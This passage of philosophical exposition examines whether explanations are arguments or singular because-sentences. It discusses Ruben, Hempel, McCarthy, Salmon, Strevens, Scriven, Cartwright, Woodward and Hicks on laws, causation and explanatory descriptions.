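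Even so, nobody would accept this as an explanation of why the peg turned black. The paint appears in the premises, but the argument derives the colour by way of a crow. It needs the statement about the paint only to be true, so that half of line 4 can be eliminated, and any other true statement would work as well. If we replace "someone dipped the peg in black paint" with "Paris is the capital of France", and change line 4 to match, we get another valid argument with true premises for the same conclusion. McCarthy's diagnosis is that the conclusion's logical dependence on the statement about the cause has nothing to do with the event's causal dependence on the cause.

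A defender could say the problem is the irrelevant law and require laws that connect this cause with this effect. Ruben considers how to state such a requirement. Requiring a single law that connects the two would be too strict. If a metal pendulum is heated, it swings more slowly. The heating explains the longer period through two laws, one about the expansion of metals and one relating length to period, and only the first is causal. So the requirement should be that one or more relevant laws connect the cause with the effect, and that at least one of them is causal.

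McCarthy has a counterexample to this too. An object's having one property causes it to have a second, and also causes a machine to predict that it will have the second. The machine is never wrong, so one can derive the prediction from the first property, and the second property from the prediction. The Koplik spots from the discussion of prediction give a more familiar case, if we pretend that the generalisations have no exceptions:

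- Every child whom the measles virus infects develops Koplik spots.
- Every child who develops Koplik spots develops a high fever.
- The measles virus infected this child.
- Therefore this child developed a high fever.

The argument includes the infection, which is the real cause of the fever, and its laws connect the two. But they do so through the spots, which do not cause the fever.

### Ruben's remedy

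None of these arguments contains a statement that the cause caused the effect, so Ruben proposes adding one as a premise. In the paint case, it would be "the dipping caused the peg to turn black". The premise could use "because" or "the reason for" instead of "cause", as long as it means that one thing depended on the other.

This premise makes all the others unnecessary. Nothing can cause an event that never happens, so "the dipping caused the peg to turn black" implies by itself that the peg turned black. Henry and the crows can go, and so could a sensible law about paint, if the argument had one. What remains is:

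- The dipping caused the peg to turn black.
- Therefore the peg turned black.

The argument is valid but trivial, because anyone who accepts the premise already has the explanation. Ruben therefore takes the explanation to be the single sentence "the peg turned black because someone dipped it in black paint". Hempel could not adopt the new premise and keep the rest of his account, because he required the conclusion to depend on a law, and with this premise it follows without one.

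However, the law becomes redundant only if the causal premise is singular. Someone could instead put the causation into the law, as in "Dipping a thing in black paint causes it to turn black." Together with the premise that someone dipped the peg, this implies that the dipping caused the peg to turn black, and so that the peg turned black. This argument is not trivial, it needs its law, and it avoids the problem in the crow example. Ruben objected to such laws in the arsenic case, mainly because the orthodox view does not allow the word "causes" in a law. That is a good objection to Hempel, but not to someone who takes causation as basic and still thinks that explanations are arguments. Ruben could reply that the argument explains the colour only by first establishing that this dipping caused it, and that this singular statement would explain the colour just as well without the law. Whether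 he is right depends on what the law adds to the explanation.

McCarthy's cases and the remedy support the claim that some full explanations are sentences and not arguments. Ruben goes further and claims that full explanations are *typically* singular sentences, or several joined by "and", but he says his reasoning does not show that they are never arguments. The claim that some are sentences is enough to refute the argument theory, which holds that all full explanations are arguments. The counterexamples to Hempel's conditions do not refute it on their own, because they show only that an argument can meet those conditions and fail to explain.

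The word "typically" seems justified because the same remedy is available wherever one event causes another. The remedy doesn't extend to explanations of regularities, which Ruben leaves aside. Explanations can still contain laws, since a because-sentence can include one.

### Is the difference only notation?

Ruben argues that sentences that explain differ from arguments rewritten as sentences. Putting "if" before an argument's premises and "then" before its conclusion turns it into a conditional. When the argument is valid, that conditional is a necessary truth, whereas sentences that explain are typically contingent. For example, "If all copper conducts electricity and this wire is copper, then this wire conducts electricity" is necessarily true, but "This wire conducts electricity because it is copper and all copper conducts electricity" would have been false if the wire had been made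 of nylon.

A because-sentence does not mean the same as a statement that an argument is sound. A defender of the argument view might compare the two, since a person who puts forward a sound argument also asserts its premises, and "these premises are true and the conclusion follows from them" is as contingent as any because-sentence. But in the flagpole case the first is false and the second is true. The reversed argument, from the shadow's length to the pole's height, is sound, but it is false that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 20 metres long.

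Ruben also points out that this defence would damage Hempel's position more than his own. Aristotle, Mill and Hempel all treated the claim that explanations are arguments as a central doctrine, and that doctrine is trivial if the difference between an argument and a sentence is trivial.

The philosopher D. H. Mellor denies that explanations are inferences. *Reasons Why Arguments And Explanations Are Different* suggests in reply that arguments need only represent the relevant facts about what must happen or is likely to happen, because we can then judge an explanation by evaluating the argument that represents it. The paint case is also a difficulty for this more modest role, since the derivation about Henry is faultless by the ordinary standards for deductive arguments but worthless as an explanation.

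### Does "because" leave the work undone?

A more serious objection is that the sentence theory doesn't analyse explanation in the way Hempel's models were meant to. Hempel offered them as explications in Rudolf Carnap's sense, which are more exact replacements for a vague concept already in use. He wanted to say what an explanation is in terms of truth, laws and logical support. If Ruben's theory amounts to the claim that "e because c" explains e whenever it is true, it seems to rely on the concept that needed analysing.

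Every theory has to take some notions as basic, though. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of these notions as a question for any theory of explanation, and observes that the earliest formal theories relied on sentences and logical deduction. McCarthy's cases are evidence that these are not enough, even together with laws and a description of the cause. Ruben partly explains "because" by holding that a because-sentence can be true only if one thing really depends on the other, causally or in some other way. His theory still needs an account of which relations these are and when a sentence about them is true.

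In *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, Nickel (2010) considers the view that an explanation is simply a true sentence of the form "p because q", and the view that it must also directly answer the why-question someone asked. On either view, substantive conditions determine which because-sentences are true. For example, an astronomer can say that the moon appears where it does because of where it was earlier, but not because of where it will be later, even though the statements about all three positions are true. Nickel argues that some conditions of this sort hold in every field, including mathematics and ethics. If so, a theory of causation could not supply all of them, since mathematical facts do not cause one another.

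The sentence theory is therefore a claim about the form of explanations, and it needs a separate account of what makes them true. Ruben gives up Hempel's hope of defining explanation without an unanalysed notion of cause, but this counts against him only if someone else can fulfil that hope. McCarthy's derivations make it less likely that adding further conditions on arguments will fulfil it.

### Salmon's reasons

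Wesley Salmon rejected the argument theory on other grounds. In *A Third Dogma of Empiricism* (1997, first published in 1977), he posed three questions that the theory makes hard to answer. The title alludes to W. V. Quine's attack on two "dogmas" of empiricism, and Salmon's third is the thesis that scientific explanations are arguments.

Salmon asked why irrelevant information does no harm to an argument but spoils an explanation. A valid deduction stays valid if someone adds a premise about the mountains of the moon, but citing birth control pills ruins the explanation of why John Jones, a man who takes them, isn't pregnant.

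He also asked whether events with low probabilities can have explanations. A particular radon atom has less than a one per cent chance of decaying in the next hour. If it does decay, and the decay is a matter of chance, then the earlier facts gave excellent reason to expect that it would not. An argument is not a good one if its premises make its conclusion improbable. So either nothing explains the decay, or its explanation is not an argument.

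Salmon's remaining question was why explanations should have to follow the order of time when arguments don't. An astronomer can calculate both past and future eclipses from the present positions of the sun, the earth and the moon, and both calculations are good arguments. But the present positions don't seem to explain an eclipse that happened a thousand years ago.

These reasons differ in strength. A defender of the view that explanations are arguments could answer the question about irrelevance by finding a principled way to remove whatever an explanation doesn't need. Hempel, who allowed later events to help explain earlier ones, would have rejected the assumption behind the question about time. The point about low probabilities is harder to answer, but it has no force for anyone who thinks improbable chance events have no explanation. Ruben agrees with Salmon about irrelevance and does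 not commit himself on low probabilities. He doesn't need to, because the peg and the paint would be just as much of a problem if nothing happened by chance.

### Deductions that follow the causes

Michael Strevens again gives deduction a central role in explanation in *Depth* (2008), perhaps the strongest modern defence of that role. He starts from causal influence as fundamental physics describes it and leaves open what it ultimately is. On his account, we explain an event by giving true statements that *causally entail* that it occurred. This means that the statements imply that the event occurred, and the steps of the derivation mirror part of the causal process that produced it.

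Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, sets out the definition in more detail. Each step of the derivation must apply *modus ponens*, the inference from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". The conditional must be a causal law, which connects a property of one event with a property of another, given certain background conditions. On one view of causal influence that Strevens allows, such a law must hold because the later event's property depends on the earlier event's, meaning that a change in the earlier property would have changed the later one.

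Strevens then removes every premise that the derivation does not need, and weakens others as far as the derivation allows. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock. A complete physical description of the throw would include the rock's colour and exact mass. Strevens removes the colour and replaces the exact mass with a range of masses. The remaining premises describe what made a difference to whether the window broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a further requirement, "cohesion", which keeps the premises from becoming too weak. It excludes a premise such as "either a rock hit the window or a sonic boom shook it", because the two processes are too different physically.

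This account seems to exclude McCarthy's derivations. The step from dipping the peg to its turning the colour of Henry relies on line 4, which is not a law. The step from the spots to the fever relies on a generalisation that isn't a causal law, because the spots don't influence the fever. The reversed flagpole argument also fails because it runs from an effect to its cause. The account also answers two of Salmon's questions. Strevens removes premises the derivation doesn't need, including irrelevant ones, and requires the derivation to run from causes to effects.

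Strevens achieves this without a premise stating that c caused e, so his arguments are not trivial and still need their laws. Ruben considers what an argument's premises should contain, but Strevens also restricts how the conclusion may follow from them, which Ruben's argument does not rule out. The deduction is also useful because Strevens's procedure lets us find out which details mattered. We can't learn from "The window broke because Suzy threw a rock at it" that the rock's mass mattered and its colour didn't, but we can find this out with the procedure.

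The weak point is the idea of mirroring, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as largely intuitive. Hall tests it on a pre-empted cause, using five simple "neurons" that make one another fire or stop one another from firing. Neurons A and C fire at the same moment. C makes D fire, and D makes E fire. A would have made E fire at the same time through B, but C also stops B from firing. E therefore fires because of C, while A, like the arsenic, is a pre-empted cause.

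Hall now constructs an argument from A:

- A fires.
- The five neurons are connected in the way described.
- Nothing from outside interferes.
- The neurons obey certain laws about when they fire.
- Therefore E fires.

If C fires, E fires by way of D. If C does not fire, nothing stops B, and E fires by way of B. The conclusion follows in either case, and it would not follow without the premise that A fires.

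Strevens could exclude this argument if A had no influence on E. But Hall supposes that neurons also give off radiation, and that A's radiation makes E fire in green instead of red. A then influences how E fires, though not whether it does. On Hall's reading, a law that leads directly from the state of A and its surroundings to the state of E satisfies all the definitions, so the derivation counts as a causal entailment and A as part of an explanation of E's firing.

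The natural objection is that the real process went through D, whereas a derivation from A ought to go through B, which never fired. Hall answers that the definitions do not require a derivation to go through the intermediate steps. Strevens would need an account of which process caused the firing before he could insist that this derivation fails to mirror it, and his theory was supposed to provide that account.

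Strevens thinks that pre-emption favours an approach of this general kind. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens 2007) argues that the best treatment of pre-emption comes from J. L. Mackie's theory of causation, which Strevens revises heavily. In Mackie's theory, a cause is roughly an indispensable part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the effect. Hall proposes classifying causal processes by how similar they are. The sequence from C to E closely resembles many other cases in which one neuron makes another fire, whereas the influence of A on E does not. The proposal depends on a theory of which similarities matter, which Hall only sketches.

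Ruben and Strevens also disagree about which comes first, the causal claim or the explanation. Ruben's remedy uses "c caused e" to explain e. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens takes "c caused e" as shorthand for "c is part of a causal explanation of e". On this reading, a sentence like Ruben's means that a suitable deduction exists, much as Hempel's note says that there is treasure somewhere. But this is plausible only if Strevens can identify the suitable deductions without knowing what caused what, and Hall's neurons are a reason to doubt that he can.

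Even if he can, the result differs somewhat from Hempel's theory. The same review quotes Strevens as saying that an explanation is "something out in the world, a set of facts to be discovered". On this view, a deduction represents an explanation but is not itself the explanation. Strevens can therefore show that deductions represent explanations well without showing that explanations are arguments.

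## What laws do when they are not part of the explanation

Even if some full explanations are sentences and not arguments, explanations may still need laws, since a because-sentence can state one. Such a sentence has the general form "o is G because o is F and all F are G", where o is a particular object and F and G are properties. Ruben therefore argues separately that some full explanations contain no laws.

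On the argument theory, an explanation needs a law because "o is G" does not follow from "o is F" without one. A because-sentence doesn't have to be a deduction, so this reason does not apply to it. Anyone who still requires a law has to say what "all F are G" would add to "o is G because o is F".

### Scriven's explanations without laws

Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that an explanation can be complete without a law. In his example, William the Conqueror never invaded Scotland because he did not want the nobles' lands and had secured his border. This explanation consists only of two statements about William.

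Scriven still saw a use for general statements. If someone doubted that these two facts explain why William stayed away, a historian could cite a truism, such as that rulers seldom invade a country from which they have nothing to gain or fear. Scriven called such a statement a "role-justifying ground". It supports the claim that the two facts explain William's restraint, but it does not itself explain why he never invaded. Similarly, a witness's good eyesight is a reason to believe her statement that the car was red, but it is not part of that statement.

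Hempel replied by discussing another of Scriven's examples, in which a man reaching for a dictionary catches the table with his knee, tips over an ink bottle and ruins the carpet. Scriven held that the man can be completely certain of this explanation without knowing any physics, just as a cave-dweller could. Scriven also held that nobody could state a truly universal law that covers the accident.

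Hempel first asked what the man is claiming when he says, "The carpet was stained because I knocked the table." The man is claiming more than that one event followed another, and Hempel thought the extra claim was that events like the first generally lead to events like the second. The cave-dweller's certainty may therefore be misplaced. He might assume that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, but mercury does not stain a rug, and ink does not stain a specially treated fabric. If his explanation depends on that assumption, it is false.

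Whether anyone can state a covering law depends on what the man is explaining. Elementary laws about fluids are enough to explain why ink ran out of a full, open bottle when it tipped over. No known law would let us deduce the exact size and shape of the stain, but the man's remark doesn't explain those either.

Hempel also doubted that laws are the only role-justifying grounds. Suppose someone says that an ice cube melted because it was floating in water at room temperature. To justify this, the speaker would have to cite both a law and further particular facts, such as that the water and the air stayed near room temperature for long enough. If those facts are grounds too, the line between an explanation and its grounds looks arbitrary. *Explanations and their Justifications* (1961) had likewise argued that the distinction, in so far as anyone can draw it, is no basis for criticising Hempel's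 original model.

The ice cube example shows that Scriven cannot classify something as a mere ground just because speakers don't mention it. But it doesn't show that laws and unmentioned facts have the same status. The air stayed warm, which helped melt the ice, but the law that ice melts above 0 °C had no effect on it.

Ruben finds two claims in Scriven's example and accepts the weaker one, that William's restraint has a full explanation that contains no law. He does not commit himself on the stronger claim, that Scriven's two facts are that full explanation, because it depends on whether any laws or truisms about human action show that those two facts were enough.

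### How a law tests whether an explanation is full

In Ruben's view, the fact that o is F can be the full explanation of o's being G only if it is a law, without exceptions, that all F are G. Suppose instead that the law is more complicated:

∀x((Fx ∧ Kx ∧ Hx ∧ Jx) → Gx)

Here F, K, H and J together guarantee G, so "o is G because o is F" is only a partial explanation. For a match, F might be that someone strikes it, K that it is dry, H that oxygen surrounds it and J that the strike is hard enough. A full explanation of why the match lit would cite all four facts. It would not have to cite the law, which we use only to check that the list is complete.

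Another of Scriven's examples fails the test. The rocket stage that launched the first American satellite varied in brightness as it orbited, and scientists explained this by its rotation and asymmetrical shape. Scriven considered the explanation complete and pointed out that it contains no laws. Ruben objects that it doesn't mention the source of the light. An asymmetrical rocket spinning in total darkness would not vary in brightness, so the explanation omits a particular fact, which a law connecting shape, rotation and light would reveal.

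Something can pass the test without being an explanation. In the arsenic and bus case, everyone who eats a pound of arsenic dies within a day, yet it is false that Jones died because he ate arsenic. The test can show that a true because-sentence leaves something out, but not that a because-sentence is true.

By this standard, full explanations are almost as rare as they are on Hempel's account. Ruben accepts this, saying that their rarity reflects only the practical circumstances in which people explain things. Hempel could give the same defence, so Ruben is in a weak position to complain that everyday examples cannot refute Hempel's view.

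The test also assumes that there are enough exceptionless laws to cover everything we explain. Cartwright (1980), in *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much*, argued that there are not. One of her examples is Snell's law, which relates the angle at which light enters a material to the angle at which it continues inside. The law holds only for materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction, but an optics textbook first states it without qualification and gives this restriction some 500 pages later. In other materials, the light generally splits into two rays. She also points out that adding salt to the water makes potatoes cook faster and going to a higher altitude makes them cook more slowly, but neither generalisation covers doing both. Similarly, physics has well-known laws for diffusion, heat flow and electric current, each of which applies when a single cause is at work, but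 no general theory of how to combine them.

Cartwright thinks that people can explain an event successfully without knowing a law that covers it. She once planted camellias in composted manure that was still warm. Camellias grow well in rich soil, but their roots cannot tolerate heat, so she did not know what to expect. When many of them died, she concluded that the hot soil had killed them. She knew of no law that camellias die in soil that is both hot and rich, and some survive in it. A defender of Hempel may reply that some unknown difference between the plants would bring each case under a law. Cartwright answers that this only assures us that an explanation exists, without giving one. There may also be no such law, since nature may leave most of what happens undetermined, even statistically.

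Cartwright was criticising Hempel's models and others like them, but the same difficulty applies to Ruben's test. If no exceptionless law covers the camellias, no list of facts about them passes the test, and their death has no full explanation. Ruben could call "because the soil was hot" a partial explanation, but there would be no full explanation for it to be part of.

Allowing laws that give only probabilities would help a little. Cartwright imagines that 62 per cent of camellias in exactly these circumstances die, the rest survive, and there is nothing more to know, so a list of the circumstances would be complete. But someone who knew the list and the percentages would still not know that the heat explains the deaths and the rich soil explains the survivals, which Cartwright says one has to learn from a gardening book.

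Another option is to be less strict about what counts as a law, as John Skorupski is in his reply to Ruben, *Explanation and Understanding in Social Science*. He argues that many causal generalisations deserve to be called laws even though they hold only against an unspecified background or when nothing interferes. Otherwise we would conclude too quickly that only fundamental physics explains anything. This is a reasonable way to use the word, and it lets the social sciences have laws. But such laws can't do the job Ruben gives to laws, because his test is supposed to reveal the conditions they leave unspecified.

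### Why flat generalisations add nothing

Suppose that all F are G, and that being F is the only thing about o that matters to its being G. Expanding "o is G because o is F" to "o is G because o is F and all F are G" then adds only information about other objects, and Ruben sees no way for that information to be relevant to o. He considers Mill's stock example, the Duke of Wellington, who was mortal because he was a man. If the Duke's being a man explains his mortality, the mortality of men who lived far away or long ago adds nothing to the explanation, and if it doesn't, their mortality cannot explain his either. David Hume raised a similar question about causation when he asked how we could learn from a hundred exactly similar cases what we cannot learn from one.

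Ruben accepts that explanations are general in some way. In "o is G because o is F", o's being F explains its being G, and it doesn't matter which particular thing o is. Any relevantly similar thing that is F and G therefore has the same explanation. For Ruben this generality comes from the properties, so an explanation doesn't need to include a law to be general.

"All men are mortal" is a *flat generalisation*, one that uses only the vocabulary already used to describe the case. An opponent may call the example unfair, because no scientist would explain the Duke's mortality that way. A biologist would cite general truths about the fragility of living things built from hydrocarbons. Ruben agrees that these truths help, but thinks the objection supports his view. If laws explained simply by being general, flat generalisations would also help, at least a little. Since they don't, the deeper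 generalisation must help by describing the Duke in a new way.

Once people have the deeper vocabulary, they can use it to describe the Duke directly. The explanation "He was mortal because his body consisted of fragile hydrocarbon compounds" needs no law. Without a deeper vocabulary, the only available law is a flat one, which doesn't help. Ruben concludes that a law belongs in a singular explanation only between these two situations, when a speaker wants to keep the everyday words "man" and "mortal" and also introduce the scientific ones. He thinks this is why scientific explanations so often include laws.

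Even a flat generalisation can help someone who is puzzled. If we tell someone surprised by the Duke's death that all men die, they learn that it was not unusual. But Ruben distinguishes showing that something is not unusual from explaining it.

This argument is persuasive for "all men are mortal", which doesn't imply anything about what would have happened to the Duke if he had not been a man. It is less persuasive for laws that relate quantities. The equation for the final temperature of the copper and the water also implies that if the copper had started at 100 °C instead of 60 °C, both would have ended up at 25 °C instead of 22.5 °C. That is information about this copper and this water, so we can't dismiss it as about other cases. The equation already contains this information while mentioning only masses, specific heats and temperatures, although Ruben could say that the law of conservation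 of energy contributes a deeper concept, energy.

### Choosing the right description

Laws also help determine which descriptions of a cause explain its effect. Suppose someone strikes a match, it lights, and the striking was the second-to-last event in the match's history. "The match lit because someone struck it" explains the lighting, but "the match lit because the second-to-last event in its history occurred" does not, although both mention the same event.

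Ruben follows Aristotle in holding that laws determine which description of an event is explanatory. The striking of a match might also be described as the last event but one, but no law connects being the last event but one with lighting. The laws of physics and chemistry do connect striking with lighting, by way of friction and heat, even though no law of nature is about striking matches. Laws therefore determine which singular sentence is the explanation, but they need not appear in it.

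The same rule seems to handle the lump of sugar, since chemistry connects dissolving with water and not with blessings. This depends on "all sugar dissolves in holy water" being true without being a law, because if it were a law, the rule would count "holy water" as an explanatory description. Ruben's rule therefore needs a criterion for laws as much as Hempel's account does, even though it leaves laws out of explanations.

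### Unification

Michael Friedman gave a different reason for thinking that generality is essential to explanation. In a passage that Ruben quotes, he discusses the theory that gases consist of tiny molecules that obey Newton's laws. This theory lets physicists explain the Boyle–Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas. Friedman considers this only a small part of what they gain, because they can also explain many other laws about gases and connect the behaviour of gases with that of many other things. Philip Kitcher developed the idea into a theory on which an explanation is a derivation that belongs to the most unified system available, roughly the one that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument.

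Ruben thinks unification is a worthwhile aim, but separate from explanation. If the Duke's own hydrocarbon constitution did not explain his mortality, the fragility of other living things could not explain it either. A deeper vocabulary gives insight into a phenomenon even if it applies to nothing else. On this view, the theory of molecules would explain the behaviour of gases just as well if only gases had molecules.

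The argument will not persuade anyone who holds Kitcher's theory. It assumes that what makes an explanation good lies in the case at hand, whereas Kitcher holds that a derivation explains because of the system it belongs to. He could also ask how Ruben tells a deeper vocabulary from a merely different one, since a natural answer is that the deeper one applies more widely.

### Laws behind singular causal claims

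Hempel also kept laws in explanations by arguing that every singular causal claim implies one. *Causation and Explanation* (2002) uses "the basic thesis" for the view that the D-N model captures all causal explanations of singular events.

A particular event happens only once, so "event a caused event b" can't mean that whenever a occurs, b occurs. Hempel therefore read causal claims, such as the one about the cigarette and the haystack, as implying laws about kinds of event. Scriven had suggested that a causal claim commits the speaker only to the weaker claim that an identical cause would produce an identical effect. Hempel objected that a cause identical with a in every respect, including time and place, could never occur again.

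The kinds must also not be too narrow. Hempel considers the statement that anyone exactly like Hitler, in exactly the same circumstances, decides to invade Russia. Only Hitler is exactly like Hitler, so the statement is equivalent to "Hitler decided to invade Russia" and does not explain why he did.

Hempel distinguished what a causal claim implies from the evidence needed to support it. When he wrote in 1965, statistics supported the claim that smoking causes lung cancer, but nobody could state the exact conditions under which it does. In his view, the claim implied that such conditions and a law about them existed, and it gave researchers a reason to look for both.

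Donald Davidson held a related but weaker view. He thought that if one event caused another, some strict law covers them, but perhaps only under descriptions the speaker has never heard of. The law behind the ruined carpet might be about forces and molecules rather than knees and ink bottles. This explains how the cave-dweller can know what ruined the carpet, but it also makes it less plausible that the law is part of the explanation he gives. In a note to *Singular Explanation and the Social Sciences*, Ruben refers to Thomas Nickles, who developed the idea that such strict laws may not explain anything. A law about molecules could cover the accident without bearing on the features that puzzled us.

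James Woodward doubts that there has to be a hidden law. Philosophers have often been suspicious of the idea that one particular event simply makes another happen. They hoped to analyse claims that one event caused another into laws and non-causal facts about the events. If that were possible, every true causal claim would need a law. Woodward argues that the analysis fails, which removes an important reason for believing in the laws but does not prove that there are none.

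Ruben can leave this question open because a sentence can imply something without containing it. "The peg turned black" implies that the peg did not turn green, but is not partly about green. Ruben says that when o's being F fully explains o's being G, the explanation implies or presupposes that all F are G. Hempel counts this law as part of the explanation, and Ruben does not. Skorupski's reply, *Explanation and Understanding in Social Science*, notes Ruben's admission that the distance between his view and the covering-law theory "is not as great as it may first appear to be".

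The distance between a singular explanation and a law is smaller still if laws are relations between properties, as Dretske and Armstrong believed. Being F would then bring with it being G, and it would follow that all F are G. But Ruben leaves out the generalisation because "o is G because o is F" already connects being F with being G. If that connection is the law, the singular sentence comes close to stating it. Ruben could reply that the sentence connects the properties only in o's case, but this would be hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing in the explanation depends on the object being o. His conclusion that full explanations can omit laws is therefore much more secure on the orthodox view, where a law is a statement about all the cases.

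### Generalisations that hold under intervention

Woodward's own theory falls between Hempel's and Ruben's. In a passage from his 2003 book that Hicks quotes, Woodward says that an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y must include a statement that another variable X has the value x, and a generalisation that relates changes in X to changes in Y. The generalisation must be *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions that change X. It need not be a law, as long as people can use it to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

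For example, doubling the weight that hangs from a spring doubles how far it stretches, within limits. This generalisation has exceptions, because a heavy enough weight ruins the spring, but it remains true under many interventions on the weight. We can therefore use it to explain why the spring has stretched by four centimetres and to say how far it would have stretched under half the weight. Mendel's law of segregation could explain the results of breeding experiments in the same way, despite its exceptions.

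Interventions also distinguish the flagpole from its shadow. If someone saws two metres off the pole, the shadow gets shorter by the amount the formula gives. But if someone shortens the shadow by shining a lamp on its far end, the pole stays the same height.

Unlike Ruben, Woodward requires an explanation to include a generalisation. Ruben's argument against flat generalisations is weaker here, because an invariant generalisation gives information about the case at hand. However, a singular sentence can sometimes convey the same information. A listener who hears "The match lit because someone struck it" can normally infer that the match would not have lit if nobody had struck it. A generalisation is harder to replace when the cause and the effect come in degrees, as when a weight stretches a spring, because a short sentence about one value is not enough to work out the others.

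### Laws as reasons why causes explain

According to Hicks, Bradford Skow holds in *Reasons Why* (2016) that laws are second-level reasons, which explain why an event's causes produced it. Skow does not count laws among the reasons why the event itself occurred.

Hicks defends a similar view with the example "This beer is bitter because it was made with lots of hops." Suppose it is a law that all heavily hopped beers are bitter. According to Hicks, the hops explain the bitterness by themselves, and the law helps to explain why the hops explain it.

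Hicks reads Scriven and Ruben as holding that a law is only evidence that one thing explains another. He rejects this because he thinks the law is part of what makes the connection explanatory. A doctor's report, by contrast, may be good evidence that a virus caused a fever without being part of what makes the virus the cause. The criticism fits Scriven better than Ruben, who also uses laws to determine which facts a full explanation must include and which descriptions explain.

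Hicks has three reasons for keeping the law out of the first-level explanation. First, the hops went into this beer on a certain day and the brewer could have used fewer, whereas a law has no date and nobody can adjust it. Second, the beer's bitterness depends causally on the hops but not on the law, so a list containing both would mix two kinds of dependence. Third, accounts like Hempel's require the explanans to logically imply the explanandum, but Hicks thinks it is enough in a scientific explanation that the bitterness follows in every possible situation where the actual laws of nature hold.

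He therefore proposes to treat laws as rules of inference. We can then infer "This beer is bitter" directly from "This beer is heavily hopped", because the law about hops permits the step. The law is not a premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Gilbert Ryle made a comparable suggestion in the middle of the last century, but Hempel thought it failed for complicated laws. For example, a rule based on the law that every metal has a melting point would take us from "This key is metal" to "There is a temperature below which this key is always solid and above which it never is." That conclusion is general, so the rule does not lead from one singular statement to another. Laws may also license an inference only in combination. From "Every F is related to something by R" and "Whatever is related to something by R is G", we can infer that o is G if o is F, but neither law alone connects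 these two statements about o. Ryle's suggestion would then require treating the whole body of laws as a single enormous rule, which Hempel thought would preserve the idea in name only.

These objections are weaker against Hicks, who requires only that the explanandum follow in a deductive system that includes the laws as rules. The system can contain many rules, and its derivations can include general statements as intermediate steps. He agrees with Hempel that treating laws as rules would leave the content of most theories of explanation largely unchanged. He argues for it because it shows the difference between what the bitterness causally depends on and what underlies that dependence.

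Hicks uses this difference to defend Humean views of laws against a charge of circularity. According to a Humean, a law is only a true generalisation with a special role in our reasoning. The law about hops is true because all heavily hopped beers, including this one, are bitter, so this beer's bitterness helps to explain the law. If the law also helps to explain why this beer is bitter, the beer's bitterness helps to explain itself.

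Hicks holds that the law explains why the hops explain the beer's bitterness, not why the beer is bitter. The fact that the hops explain the bitterness is not one of the facts that make the law true, since for that it is enough that the beers are hopped and bitter. The explanation is therefore not circular. His full answer also assumes that explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why one thing happened *rather than* another. He argues that neither assumption requires a Humean view of laws, so opponents of that view can accept both.

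Ruben's remarks about melting snow count against the view that whatever explains why the hops make the beer bitter must also help to explain why the beer is bitter. Nearly everyone can explain the melting by the warm weather, but many people cannot explain how warm air melts snow. If the second explanation were part of the first, these people would have to learn some physics before they could fully explain why the snow had melted, a consequence Hempel would have accepted.

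Excluding laws from the explanation of events raises the question of what explains regularities, such as the fact that all heavily hopped beers are bitter. Critics have argued that Humean laws can't explain them. Hicks replies that everyone who excludes laws from the explanation of events faces this challenge, whether or not they are Humean. He holds that all but a few regularities still have an explanation. He also holds that fundamental laws can directly explain why less fundamental generalisations are laws.

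## How the description of a fact decides whether it explains

According to Ruben, the striking of a match must be suitably described to explain why the match lit. Causation doesn't seem to depend on descriptions in this way. If the striking caused the match to light and was the second-to-last event in the match's history, then the second-to-last event in its history caused it to light.

In a passage that Ruben quotes, P. F. Strawson states the contrast between causation and explanation in general terms. On his view, causation is a natural relation between particular events or circumstances, like being earlier than something or close to it, while explanation is an "intellectual or rational" relation between facts or truths. For example, a hurricane moves across the sea and dies out after some days, but the fact that it struck land on a certain Monday doesn't move or die out.

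Strawson qualifies the passage with an "if" and a "perhaps". Nachigami, in a 2023 thesis, reads him as holding that causation itself relates facts, and so belongs to our vocabulary for explaining things rather than to events in nature. The contrast is worth testing even if Strawson did not fully accept it.

### The event in the newspaper

A sentence frame is a *transparent context* if replacing one expression in it with another for the same thing never changes whether the sentence is true. "Jones lives next door to …" is transparent, because if Jones lives next door to Mary, and Mary is the mayor, then Jones lives next door to the mayor. "John believes that …" is not transparent. In an example of Ruben's, John learns from a nature programme that the animal on it has a heart. The animal is the Queen's oldest corgi, but John doesn't know this, so he does not believe that the Queen's oldest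 corgi has a heart.

Ruben tests "explains" with this argument:

- The hurricane explains the loss of life.
- The hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday.
- Therefore the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life.

The argument would clearly be good if "caused" replaced "explains". Ruben thinks that the argument as worded has true premises and a false conclusion. He infers that the first premise, despite its grammar, does not state a relation between two events. In a second example, adapted from J. L. Mackie, Oedipus's marrying his mother explains the tragedy that followed, but his marrying the woman he thought least likely to bring tragedy to Thebes does not, even though both descriptions refer to the same marriage.

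In *A theory of singular causal explanation* (1984) and a later article, Woodward defended the opposite view, that in one sense of "explains", one event explains another no matter how we describe them. Suppose a short circuit explains a fire, and the fire happened to be purple and oddly shaped. Then, according to Woodward, the short circuit explains the purple, oddly shaped fire, because that is the same fire. But the short circuit doesn't explain why the fire was purple. The speaker mentions the colour only to identify the fire.

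Woodward also resists restating this in terms of facts. He argues that the short circuit does not explain the fact that exactly one fire broke out in the neighbourhood, because explaining that fact would also require explaining why no other fires broke out, and the short circuit has no bearing on that.

Ruben replies by distinguishing between giving an explanation and implying that there is one. Someone who says that the event in *The Times* explains the deaths may mean that some explanation of the deaths involves this event under another description. That is true, and a listener who read the paper can work out the explanation. But if the speaker means to give the explanation, the statement is false, which is worse than being a poor explanation. A poor explanation uses a relevant description that is badly chosen. For example, historians may want to know only that a plague reduced the population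 of tenth-century China, and a speaker who identifies the disease gives them more detail than they need. Being in the newspaper is not a relevant feature of the hurricane at any level of detail.

The two examples are not quite comparable, because Woodward changes the description of the effect, while Ruben changes the description of the cause. "Explains" could be transparent for the thing explained but not for the thing that explains it. The hurricane example would then show only that events don't explain, not that they can't be explained.

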